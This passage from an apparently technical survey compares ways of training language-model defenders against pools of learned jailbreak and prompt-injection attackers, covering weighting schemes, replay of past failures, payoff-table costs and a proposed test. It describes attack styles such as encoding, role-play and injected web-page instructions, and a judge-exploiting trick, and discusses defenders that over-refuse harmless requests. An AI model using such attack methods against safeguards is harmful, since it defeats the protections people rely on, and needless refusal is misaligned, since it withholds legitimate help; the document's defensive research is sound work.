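The resulting attacks worked on models outside the training run, but they became less varied as training went on. Two recent techniques for preventing this did not solve the problem, and the paper warns that the defender may be less robust to unfamiliar attacks as a result. Liu and colleagues had found that attacks stay more varied when the defender learns too. Both findings can be true, since a defender that keeps learning may slow the loss of variety without stopping it.

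### Keeping old parameters or old attacks

AdvGame, the method of Paulus and colleagues, retains past models only through two moving averages, which are used to generate its training conversations. The averages have a decay rate of 0.95. If this means that 95% of the old average survives each step, a past model's influence halves about every 14 steps, in a run of up to 1,000. Read literally, however, their formula gives the 95% weight to the newest model, which would leave almost no influence from earlier ones.

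Even so, removing the averages did more damage than any other change in their main comparison on Qwen2.5-7B. The attack success rate rose from 8.5% to 49.5% on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, and from 4.7% to 19.9% on HarmBench. Paulus and colleagues suggest that models trained on their own latest output overfit to recent changes. Because the averaged models write both the attacks and the replies, the comparison does not show how much of the benefit comes from training against slightly older attackers.

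*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) does store old attacks. Its attacker trains with GFlowNet, a method that aims to sample many kinds of successful prompt instead of only the best one. The attacker learns partly from a replay buffer, a store of its own recent attempts. At regular intervals, *Active Attacks* fine-tunes the defender to refuse the successful prompts found so far, empties the buffer and resets the attacker to its starting model. Prompts that worked before now receive little reward, so the new attacker has to find different ones. A second store keeps the successful prompts from every round, and the final defender trains on them.

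The procedure resembles PSRO, except that it discards the attackers and keeps only their prompts. It also weights the rounds implicitly, because each round's share of the final data depends on how many successful prompts it produced. Early rounds against a weak defender may therefore count for more than later, harder ones. A developer could correct this by drawing equally from each round.

Yun and colleagues tested defenders against prompts from all the attack methods in their comparison. Averaged over four small models, the defenders resisted attacks 91.0% of the time after GFlowNet training alone and 99.7% with the added rounds, which took 1 hour 18 minutes on top of 22 hours 34 minutes. They also report a gain of more than 400 times, but this is the ratio between the success rates of two different attackers against two different defenders. The new attacks beat the GFlowNet-trained defender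 31.28% of the time, and the GFlowNet attacks beat the new defender 0.07% of the time.

The defence rates don't measure needless refusals, which the safety fine-tuning could encourage because every example in it pairs a prompt with a refusal. The fine-tuned model did about as well as the original on six general tests, including ones on school science and arithmetic, but those tests contain few requests that look dangerous. One of the attacks that Yun and colleagues list is a question about whether it is wrong to dislike someone of a different race, which a useful model should answer.

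### A fixed attacker or a learning one

Three projects also trained a defender against an attacker that had stopped learning. Their results show how much the choice of opponent matters in the simplest case. The table gives attack success rates against the defenders after training.

| | Test | Fixed attacker | Learning attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulus and colleagues | WildJailbreak | 16.6% | 8.5% |
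| Wang and colleagues (AgentSafeEvo) | Agent-SafetyBench | 31.0% | 22.9% |
| *MAGIC* | WildJailbreak | 12.7% | 19.8% |

In MAGIC, the fixed attacker produced a defender that was harder to attack than the full method's but less useful, answering 81.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts compared with 94.5%. A version trained only on plain harmful requests, with no attacker, had the same 12.7% attack success rate as the fixed-attacker version but answered only 49.6% of harmless requests written to look harmful. Attack success alone would rank both simpler methods above the full one.

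The fixed attackers also differed in their prior training. The one in MAGIC had already learned 20 strategies, whereas Paulus and colleagues' had learned only to write in the required format. A static attacker with enough variety might therefore provide much of the benefit of a learning attacker. AgentSafeEvo is evidence against this. Its fixed attacker had learned from about 10,000 adversarial tasks of 13 types, and letting it learn further still helped.

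### Pools of opponents

GPT-Red's pool consists of defenders. In each training step, Wallace and colleagues draw a task, a defender, a goal for the attacker and a place to insert the attack, such as the result of a web search. The attacker tries out drafts on that defender, then submits a final version. The defender continues its task with the attack in place, and both models learn from the outcome. For the final run, the attacker started from GPT-5.5 and trained against past models up to and including GPT-5.5. The run used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning of a recent production model.

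The weights on the defenders matter less here than in PSRO. Because the attacker can probe each defender and tailor its attack, its best policy is the same as long as every defender has a nonzero weight. The weights affect only how much the attacker trains against each one. A defender that trains against a pool of attackers usually can't probe them, because it has to reply after seeing one prompt.

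In a smaller experiment, defenders became robust faster and ended up more robust when trained against a learning attacker than when trained against frozen ones. Wallace and colleagues then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. They trained on the half that succeeded less often and kept the stronger half for testing, which is the opposite of weighting the hardest attacks most. GPT-5.6 still resisted more than half of the attacks in each held-out set. Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on it succeeded in scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest. GPT-5.6 differs from earlier models in many other ways, so these results do not measure the effect of the pool.

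ARLAS, a 2025 system by Zizhao Wang and colleagues, keeps a pool of attackers. Its attacker learns to plant instructions in the web pages that an agent reads, and the agent trains against earlier checkpoints of the attacker as well as the newest. Liu and colleagues describe this as population-based training. If the agent trains against every checkpoint equally often, its side of the game follows fictitious play. However, neighbouring checkpoints from one run are likely to be similar, so equal weights may count one style many times. The pool is also limited because, as the AgentSafeEvo paper points out, the attacker only refines injections within the tasks it is given.

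### Replaying past failures

A developer can store the prompts that beat the defender, rather than the attackers themselves, and replay the most useful ones. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system called Safety Self-Play. As in Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender. A judge rates each reply from 1 (safe) to 5 (fully harmful), and the defender's reward drops from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.25 as the rating rises. If the reward is below a threshold, the prompt enters a pool of failures. A second pool holds the goals for which the attacker failed to write a working prompt.

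The system replays the items with the highest values of

$$(1-\bar r_i) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}} ,$$

where *r̄*ᵢ is the latest reward on item *i*, *n*ᵢ is the number of times the system has replayed it, *N* is the number of items in the pool and *c* is a constant. The first term favours prompts that still work. The second favours prompts that the system has rarely replayed. This is an upper-confidence rule, so called because it ranks each option by an optimistic estimate of its value.

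In a pool of 1,000 prompts with *c* = 0.5, a prompt that still beats the defender completely after 20 replays scores 1 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 1.29. Another prompt that earned the defender a reward of 0.5 and has not been replayed scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.63 = 1.81, so it is replayed first. If its reward stays at 0.5, its score falls below 1.29 after two replays.

A prompt leaves the pool once the defender's reward reaches the threshold. This saves training time, but it removes the protection that an archive of old opponents provides against forgetting. If the defender later loses the skill, the prompt returns only if the attacker happens to write it again.

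An ablation separates the effect of replay from that of the sampling rule. Each figure below is the mean of the success rates reported for six attack methods.

| Model | No replay | Replay without the rule | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.1% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 4.6% | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 9.4% | 8.4% | 6.5% |
| Mistral3-8B | 6.5% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

The rule roughly halved attack success on Qwen and Llama but made little difference on Mistral, where replay without it did slightly better against three of the six attacks. The paper nevertheless describes the full method as consistently best. It also gives two results for one attack on Vicuna, 10.1% in this test and 5.1% in the main comparison. The test used stored prompts, which cannot adapt to the defender as a stored attacker could.

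### Three objectives for attack styles

Suppose a developer has one defender in training and prompts in several attack styles. Let *L*ₖ be the defender's loss on style *k*, meaning its attack success rate plus any penalty for needless refusals. The simplest objective is to minimize the average loss over all *K* styles:

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_k L_k(\theta) ,$$

where θ stands for the defender's parameters. This is uniform sampling over styles. The alternative is to minimize the loss on the worst style:

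$$\min_\theta\; \max_k\; L_k(\theta) .$$

The two objectives can prefer different defenders, as these invented losses show:

| | Role-play | Persuasion | Encoding | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender X | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Defender Y | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

X is better if real users attack with the three styles equally often, but Y is better if an adversary can find out that encoding works and use only that.

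Training only on the currently worst style is unstable, because the worst style can change after every update. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use weights that grow with each group's loss. Applied to attack styles, their objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \max_q\; \sum_k q_k L_k(\theta) ,$$

where the weights *q*ₖ are nonnegative and add up to 1. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so the best choice of *q* puts all the weight on the worst style. The objective is therefore the same as the worst-style loss, but the algorithm approaches it gradually. After each batch, the algorithm updates the weights, and the defender takes a training step on the loss with the new weights.

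The update is multiplicative weights, with attack styles as the attackers and the defender's losses as their payoffs. It multiplies each weight *q*ₖ by *e*^(η*L*ₖ) and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The opponent is a model in training instead of a mixture of finished models. Each update requires only the current defender's column of a payoff table, which ordinary training conversations can supply.

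Suppose the three styles start with equal weights, the step size η is 1, and the losses are 0.1 for role-play, 0.3 for persuasion and 0.6 for encoding.

| | Role-play | Persuasion | Encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old weight | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Loss | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Factor *e*^loss | 1.105 | 1.350 | 1.822 |
| New weight | 0.258 | 0.316 | 0.426 |

The factors sum to 4.277, and dividing each by this sum gives the new weights. The weighted loss rises from 0.333 to 0.376, and the defender's next step concentrates more on encoding. If the weights start equal, each style's weight depends on the sum of its past losses. Encoding will therefore keep a large weight for a while even after the defender has learned to resist it, which gives some protection against forgetting.

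Sagawa and colleagues prove convergence for convex losses and, as with the other solvers, the result applies to the average of the models over the run. Language models do not have convex losses, so a developer should check the finished defender on every attack style.

### Evidence from image classifiers and language models

Sagawa and colleagues also found that the weights can stop helping in large networks. A network that fits all its training examples has almost no loss on any group, even if it does badly on new examples from some groups, so the training losses give little basis for weighting one group over another. With stronger regularization, which limits overfitting, their method raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points in one language task and two image tasks. The equivalent precaution in red teaming is to compute each style's loss on new attacks.

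In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) had already compared average and worst-case training on image classifiers, where an attack is a small change to an image and the styles are different ways of measuring its size. They trained on either every type of change or only the most damaging type for each image. Neither method produced a classifier that matched the robustness of classifiers trained against one type alone. On handwritten digits, training against three types gave only about 50% accuracy under attack.

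*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) did better by choosing the most damaging type of image change at each step of constructing the attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, its classifier was right about 47% of the time against the worst of three types, compared with about 41% for earlier methods. These experiments show that defending against one type can weaken the defence against another, but attack styles in language overlap in ways that these image changes do not.

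The closest test with language models is *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025). It combines rewritten prompts with small changes to the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model. The evaluation counts a request as broken if at least one of several attacks succeeds. This is stricter than counting only the most successful attack style, because two styles that each succeed on a different 30% of requests together break 60%. MixAT kept the share of broken requests below 20%, compared with more than 50% for earlier defences. The comparison supports training on more than one kind of attack, but it does not test different weights for the same kinds.

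### When one style absorbs the weight

Loss-based weighting relies on the assumption that more training will reduce a high loss. Suppose the defender cannot improve against encoding attacks, so its loss on them stays at 0.6 while its loss on the other two styles stays at 0.2. With η = 0.1 and equal starting weights, encoding has 79% of the weight after 50 updates and 96% after 100. Each of the other styles then has less than 2%, and the defender may forget how to resist them.

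The worst-style objective would not reflect this damage, because losses of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 have the same maximum as losses of 0.6 for all three styles. The averages differ, which is one reason to report both the average and the maximum. Giving each style a minimum weight also limits the harm.

A style that the judge mislabels can have the same effect. In one task from GPT-Red's training, the defender had instructions never to use Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for an answer in Chinese. Any Chinese answer failed the automatic check, although the instruction was presumably aimed at emojis and similar signs. Wallace and colleagues call such ambiguous cases a common trick of their attackers. Loss-based weights would direct more training to such cases, and in this task the defender could reduce its loss only by refusing to write Chinese.

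A developer can correct for unlearnable styles by training a specialist defender on each style and subtracting its final loss from the main defender's loss. If both defenders stay at a loss of 0.6 on encoding, the corrected loss is zero and the weight on encoding stops growing. This takes an extra training run for each style, and it helps with mislabelled styles only if the specialist does not learn to satisfy the judge by refusing.

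AgentSafeEvo uses a cheaper signal. For each adversarial task, the defender makes several attempts, and Wang and colleagues measure how much its rewards vary. If σᵢ is the standard deviation of the rewards on task *i* and σ̄ is the average over tasks from the same starting point, the weight is

$$w_i = 1 + \lambda\,\frac{\sigma_i-\bar\sigma}{\max_j|\sigma_j-\bar\sigma|} .$$

Suppose the defender's success rates on three tasks are 0%, 50% and 100%. With rewards of −2 for failure and 2 for success, the standard deviations are 0, 2 and 0. With λ = 0.5, the weights are 0.75, 1.5 and 0.75, so the task it always fails gets half the weight of the task it sometimes completes.

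The weight on the hopeless task makes no difference to the defender. GRPO trains on differences in reward between attempts, so the defender learns nothing from a task on which all attempts earn the same reward. The weight does affect the attacker, which still earns its highest reward for writing impossible tasks but now learns less from them.

Compared with unweighted training, these weights lowered attack success on Agent-SafetyBench from 22.9% to 17.8%. They also raised accuracy on ALFWorld, a test of household tasks in a simulated environment, from 36.7% to 43.7%. When Wang and colleagues weighted only the attacker's updates, attack success fell further, to 14.1%, but accuracy on ALFWorld dropped to 29.1%. They conclude that using the same weights for both models gives the best balance.

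Weighting tasks by variation in reward works poorly when the judge is unreliable. If the judge labels replies to some task almost at random, the defender's rewards vary widely even when its behaviour does not change, and the task gets a high weight. Safety Self-Play has a related problem. If the judge always marks safe replies to a prompt as fully harmful, that prompt never leaves the pool and always scores above 1. A developer should therefore have people read a sample of the replies that count as failures before giving any style or prompt more training.

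## What a solver costs and gains compared with uniform sampling

Growing a pool of attackers takes a lot of compute, but sampling uniformly from that pool takes nearly as much as using a solver. The solver also needs a payoff table, which would add about 4% to the number of conversations at the scale of the Red Teaming Game, assuming 100 conversations per cell. The gain from using a solver is much less certain. No red-teaming study of language models appears to compare Nash weights with uniform weights at equal compute, so the nearest evidence comes from small games, simulated robots and programs written by language models.

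### Training the models

In the Red Teaming Game, each best response took about 20,000 three-round conversations. Ma and colleagues trained one attacker and one defender in each of 15 iterations, which makes

$$2 \times 15 \times 20{,}000 = 600{,}000$$

conversations. An attacker trained on one fixed defender also took about 20,000, so the two pools cost 30 times as much as that attacker. Every new model restarted from the same point, so the last defender itself learned from only 20,000 conversations. The other 580,000 trained the rest of the two pools.

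None of this depends on the solver's weights, because a developer who samples the growing pools uniformly trains just as many models for just as long. The factor of 30 is a reason to doubt whether growing a pool is worthwhile, but it isn't a reason to reject the solver.

### Filling the table

After 15 iterations each side has 16 models, counting the one it started with, so the table has 256 cells. When each side goes from *k* models to *k* + 1, the table gains 2*k* + 1 cells, which comes to 31 in the last iteration. Ma and colleagues do not report how many conversations they used per cell. The cost depends heavily on that number:

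| Conversations per cell | Conversations for the table | Compared with training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25,600 | 4% |
| 460 | 118,000 | 20% |
| 1,840 | 471,000 | 79% |
| 2,344 | 600,000 | 100% |

A success rate estimated from 100 conversations has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. Under the bound from Tuyls and colleagues, about 460 conversations per cell would keep all 256 estimates within 10 points of their true values with 95% confidence, and about 1,840 would keep them within 5 points.

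The table also grows faster than the training. With *T* iterations, *N* training conversations per model and *n* conversations per cell, the ratio of table to training is

$$\frac{n\,(T+1)^2}{2\,T N} .$$

Filling the table takes as much work as training only after about 400 iterations at 100 conversations per cell, but after about 20 iterations at 1,840 per cell.

These figures overstate the table's share of the compute, because a conversation for the table needs only two models to write it and a judge to score it. A training conversation also needs a critic (a model that predicts future reward), a comparison with the starting model and the gradient steps that change the parameters. If a training conversation therefore takes three times as much compute, the table's share at 100 conversations per cell falls from 4% to 1.4%.

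A developer who samples uniformly may still want much of the table to choose which defender to deploy. Comparing candidates by their worst results requires testing each one against every attacker, which fills the same cells. If the developer would measure the table for evaluation anyway, the solver adds almost no work.

### Solving and storing

Solving the table takes negligible compute. In one of their baselines, Li and colleagues ran 10,000 steps of regret matching, another iterative solver, each time the pool grew. For a 16-by-16 table, that many steps take about 5 million multiplications, while a model with 3 billion parameters uses about 3 billion to produce a single token.

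Storage needs are also modest, because Ma and colleagues saved an adapter for each new model instead of a full copy. For a 4,096 × 4,096 layer, a rank-128 adapter, the size they used, stores 2 × 4,096 × 128 numbers, one sixteenth as many as the full layer. At that ratio, 30 adapters take up about as much space as two full models. Uniform sampling also requires storing these adapters.

### Ways to cut the cost of the table

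The measurements that take the least extra compute are those that training has already made. While a new defender trains, it talks to the attackers in the pool, and the judge scores every reply. Suppose the developer counts only the last 2,000 of the 20,000 conversations, when the defender has nearly stopped changing. With 16 attackers sampled uniformly, that gives 125 conversations for each. Training a new attacker fills its row in the same way, so the only new cell left to measure is the one where the two new models meet. These estimates may be biased because the models have practised on the training requests. Testing the models on a sample of fresh requests would show how large the bias is.

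Reusing training conversations to estimate payoffs works best with uniform sampling. Under Nash weights, an attacker with zero weight has no training conversations with the new defender, so the developer has to measure the payoff for that pair separately.

Some messages can be reused in several cells. An attacker that writes single prompts without seeing any reply can write them once and send them to every defender. Attackers that respond to the defender allow less reuse. In the Red Teaming Game, the opening prompt comes from a dataset, so all 16 attackers can share a defender's first reply. This saves nearly a fifth of the writing, because that reply is one of the five messages the models produce in each conversation and is generated once instead of 16 times.

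A developer can also use fewer conversations to measure weak attackers. An attacker that does worse than another against every defender gets no weight, and 20 conversations with each new defender may be enough to check that this is still true. An attacker with a true success rate of 20% would fail in all 20 only about 1% of the time. Dropping the attacker altogether is riskier, because the next defender may be weak against it.

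For the remaining cells, the developer can concentrate on those that most affect the result, or estimate some from others. Lanier and colleagues tested a method called RWPS during PSRO runs, as new strategies were being added. RWPS predicts cells partly from measurements made in earlier iterations. At first it did worse than spreading simulations evenly over the table, with an exploitability of 0.262 compared with 0.208, because it had no earlier measurements to use. It then overtook even spreading, and its lead grew with each iteration. A red-team run of five iterations may therefore be too short to benefit from such a method. In another comparison, even spreading was good enough at the smallest and largest simulation budgets.

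Other methods don't need a complete table. The parallel version of PSRO by Lanctot and colleagues uses bandit solvers, which learn only from the pairs they draw. One of these, Exp3, is a form of multiplicative weights that divides each result by the probability that its attacker was drawn. A success by an attacker drawn 5% of the time therefore counts 20 times. This corrects for how rarely the attacker is drawn, but it also makes the estimate noisy. With 16 attackers and a floor that spreads 40% of the weight evenly, each attacker is drawn at least 2.5% of the time, so no result counts more than 40 times.

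Cadet and colleagues use an even simpler rule in their simulated cyber defence. They test each new defender against every opponent in the pool and turn the scores into weights with a softmax function. For red teaming, if *s*ᵢ is attacker *i*'s success rate against the newest defender, the weights could be

$$x_i = \frac{e^{\beta s_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta s_k}} ,$$

where β controls how uneven they are. Against D3 in the three-by-three example, A, B and C succeed 20%, 20% and 40% of the time. With β = 1, C gets a weight of 0.38, and with β = 10 it gets 0.79. The rule needs only one new column per iteration, but it ignores the older defenders and offers no minimax guarantee.

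Two recent papers address the more resource-intensive parts of PSRO in general. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) aims to remove simulated matches from the method, and *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to train the best responses on less data.

### Solver comparisons on small games

Lanctot and colleagues expected both uniform and Nash weights to cause problems. Fictitious play weights policies uniformly regardless of which policies they are, so it can put more weight on one only by producing the same best response repeatedly. Their own solvers set a minimum weight for each policy as a compromise between uniform and Nash weights.

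Li and colleagues compared solvers on their 18 games, running each for 100 iterations. The baselines included uniform weights and, in two-player games, Nash weights. The solver that a language model designed and its simplified version both ranked in the top three on every game, and they had the lowest exploitability on 12.

The simplified solver, called PM-PSRO, subtracts the pool's average payoff from each policy's payoff, adds up the differences over many steps, and sets the weights in proportion to the positive totals. It returns the average of the weights over all steps. If both sides of the three-by-three example start with uniform weights, the attackers' differences are +0.067 for A, 0 for B and −0.067 for C, so A gets all the weight in the next step. The method has no proof of convergence.

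These results show that the choice of solver can matter when best responses and payoffs are computed exactly. The experiments did not account for the effort of measuring payoffs or test how the solvers cope with noise. The largest game had about 348,000 information states, which are the situations a player can distinguish, and red teaming has vastly more.

Li and colleagues also tested the solvers on randomly generated payoff tables, but only with three or more players. They left out two-player zero-sum tables because Nash weights from linear programming "trivially" dominate there. Nash weights do dominate once the pool contains every strategy, because their exploitability is then zero. But McAleer and colleagues showed with a three-by-three game that they need not dominate while the pool is incomplete, as it always is in red teaming.

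Balduzzi and colleagues, however, found that uniform weights did about as well as Nash weights in two resource-allocation games. The benchmark evidence therefore doesn't favour either in general.

### Programs written against a Nash mixture

Language models play a larger part in *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026), where Gemini 2.5 Pro writes each best response as a program. One of the games is rock-paper-scissors repeated 1,000 times, in which a program can look for patterns in its opponent's moves. After 20 iterations, the researchers tested the equilibrium mixture of programs against 43 hand-written ones, most of them from old competitions.

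The language model needs information about the opponents it is writing programs against. Hennes and colleagues gave it all the opponents, only those above a minimum Nash weight, or only the five with the highest weights. They also varied whether it saw the opponents' code or a description, and whether it could revise a losing program. The table shows the mixture's average loss to the opponent that does best against it, so lower is better.

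| | No filter | Minimum weight | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, with revision | 83.2 ± 27.4 | 183.2 ± 67.7 | 37.7 ± 10.6 |
| Code, single attempt | 220.9 ± 92.7 | 109.5 ± 30.1 | 95.8 ± 17.9 |
| Descriptions, with revision | 31.6 ± 12.4 | 137.0 ± 41.6 | 185.2 ± 98.5 |
| Descriptions, single attempt | 66.7 ± 25.9 | 111.0 ± 45.2 | 93.5 ± 23.5 |

Hennes and colleagues suggest that the equilibrium often puts most of its weight on the newest program. When this happens, the minimum-weight filter leaves the language model with a single opponent, and the model writes a narrow program that beats that opponent but loses to others.

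The results fit this explanation only loosely. The minimum-weight filter never did best, though it beat the top-five filter when the model revised programs from descriptions. In both single-attempt settings, the two filters differed by less than the uncertainty, with only five runs for each entry. The experiment also did not compare Nash with uniform weights, because the revision step still scored each program against the equilibrium mixture. For red teaming, the experiment gives some support for a minimum weight for every attacker, since a defender trained almost entirely on the newest attacker could become narrow in the same way.

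Their results in repeated Leduc poker suggest that the quality of the best responses may matter more than the weights. Every method used an equilibrium of the pool as a guide, but they produced their best responses differently. Against a near-optimal opponent, the final mixture lost 58.4 points per match when reinforcement learning trained the best responses and 19.6 when the language model wrote each program in one attempt. Revising the programs cut the loss to 9.8, and a large evolutionary search cut it to 4.4. A developer with spare compute might therefore gain more by training attackers for longer than by measuring the table more precisely.

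### Nash and uniform mixtures at test time

One study with language models, *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), compares Nash, uniform and newest-only choices, but on the defending side. GPT-5.2 writes test environments, such as mazes and traffic scenes, and programs that try to solve them. The environments correspond to attackers and the programs to defenders. The payoff table uses 100 trials per cell, and its equilibrium gives the probability of using each program. The success rates below are for environments not used in the run.

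| | Newest program | Uniform mixture | Nash mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with six rooms | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| Maze with a key and a door | 100% | 62% | 100% |
| Maze with a locked room | 100% | 66% | 100% |
| Driving in an unfamiliar town | 62% | 13% | 71% |

The uniform mixture does badly because it often picks an early program that cannot solve the task. A developer who used a randomly chosen old defender to answer users would have the same problem. Weak attackers in a training pool do less damage, since they take up training time but don't answer users.

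The Nash mixture matches the newest program on all three mazes. Its 9-point lead in driving comes from only two runs, with standard deviations of 5 and 9 points, so it could be due to chance. On the environments from the run itself, Sygkounas and colleagues found that the newest program lost performance on some earlier environments, while the Nash mixture maintained its performance by reusing older programs.

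Their results can't show how to weight attackers, because each new program is written only for the latest environment. The equilibrium determines which programs the next environment must defeat and which program to use at test time, but not how often a program is run in each environment during development.

### Uniform pools in robot control

The best evidence for uniform sampling comes from Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*. They trained simulated robots to walk or run while an adversary disturbed their movements. With a single adversary, the robot can learn to cancel just one disturbance. If the wind always comes from the north, for example, the robot learns to lean north and may fall when the wind stops or turns.

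Vinitsky and colleagues instead trained a pool of adversaries from random starting settings and drew one uniformly for each trial. For all three simulated robots, training against the pool produced more robustness than training against a single adversary. Robots trained against the pool also resisted new adversaries, which could easily exploit robots trained against only one. The pool needed no explicit reward for variety, because a robot that adapted to one adversary still had weaknesses that another could exploit.

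This kind of pool also takes much less compute to train than the one in the Red Teaming Game. All the adversaries learn at the same time as the robot, and each learns only from the trials it takes part in. In red teaming, 20,000 conversations could train one defender and five attackers together, with about 4,000 conversations for each attacker. Vinitsky and colleagues expected diminishing returns from larger pools because each added adversary leaves less practice for the others.

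A payoff table would be of little use here because each update changes the adversaries and makes the old entries outdated. The study did not test a solved mixture, so it supports using a pool rather than a single adversary but does not show that uniform weights are best. Vinitsky and colleagues mention training only against the strongest adversaries in the pool as a possible refinement.

### When each choice pays

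Uniform sampling is a sensible default for a small pool of attackers that use different methods and succeed about equally often. It also suits attackers that are still learning, and cases where the judge is too unreliable for differences between cells of the payoff matrix to be meaningful. A developer doesn't need a solver when the newest attacker does better than the others against every defender.

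A solver helps more when the pool is large and uneven. If 3 of 16 attackers get all the Nash weight, uniform sampling gives those three only 3,750 of 20,000 conversations. The other 16,250 go to attackers that the current mixture of defenders already handles. Near-copies in the pool also make uniform sampling more wasteful, although merging them by hand may be enough.

The new defender's starting point determines whether those 16,250 conversations are wasted. If training continues from the previous defender, the new one may need only occasional training on old attacks. If every defender restarts from the unmodified model, as in the Red Teaming Game, the new one never learns to resist attackers with zero weight, unless training against other attackers also protects against them. Restarting is therefore a reason to use uniform sampling, or at least to give every attacker a substantial minimum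 weight.

A small gain in training efficiency is enough to justify the solver. At 100 conversations per cell, filling the table takes the equivalent of 853 extra conversations for each of the 30 models. Nash weights make up for this if 20,000 training conversations under them are as useful as 20,853 under uniform sampling. The greater risk is that they make training worse by leaving attackers out.

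Combining Nash weights with uniform sampling limits that risk. If half the conversations follow the Nash weights and half are uniform, each attacker in a pool of 16 appears in at least 3% of conversations, and the attackers that the solver selects still get at least half their Nash weight.

### An equal-compute test

Repeating the whole Red Teaming Game with different weights would be expensive, and the pools would soon contain different attackers. A cheaper test would freeze one pool of attackers and train only new defenders. All of them would start from the same model and use the same requests and judge, with a penalty for refusing harmless requests. Four sets of weights would be worth comparing:

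- all the weight on the newest attacker
- uniform weights
- Nash weights
- the Nash weights shuffled at random among the attackers

The shuffled weights are as uneven as the Nash weights but contain no information about which attackers matter. If they work just as well, the benefit comes from concentrating on a few attackers rather than from solving the game. Lanier and colleagues used a similar control for their table-filling method, replacing the information it relies on with uninformative data.

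The pool's table must not have a saddle point. Otherwise the Nash weights may all go to the newest attacker, which would make two of the four options the same. The pool should also contain attackers from different origins, since checkpoints from a single run are more likely to form a simple ranking.

To equalize compute, the developer would give the uniform and newest-only defenders extra training instead of filling in the table. In the last iteration of the Red Teaming Game, 31 new cells at 100 conversations each would take 3,100 conversations, enough for at most 1,550 extra training conversations for each of the two new models. That number should be smaller if a training conversation takes more compute than a table conversation.

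The number of runs matters as much as the size of each. If attack success rate has a standard deviation of 5 points across defenders trained in the same way, each option needs eight runs for a 5-point difference between options to be twice its standard error. Four options with eight runs each need 640,000 conversations, about as many as the original Red Teaming Game used.

The main measure should be the success rate of new attackers, each trained against one finished defender with the same amount of compute. At 20,000 conversations per attacker, this doubles the total compute, but testing only against the frozen pool would favour defenders that had memorized its attacks. Separate results for the old attackers would show whether the Nash-weighted defenders had failed to learn to resist those with zero weight. A set of harmless requests would show whether any defender had become safer only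 by refusing more.

If Nash weights do better in this test, the next step is to let the pools grow, since the weights also affect which attackers training produces. The developer could then compare the finished pools by the exploitability of their best mixtures, as Wang and Wellman propose. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) calls this measure population exploitability. Eight runs of five iterations with uniform weights and eight with Nash weights would take 3.2 million training conversations in total, so it makes sense to run the frozen-pool test first.
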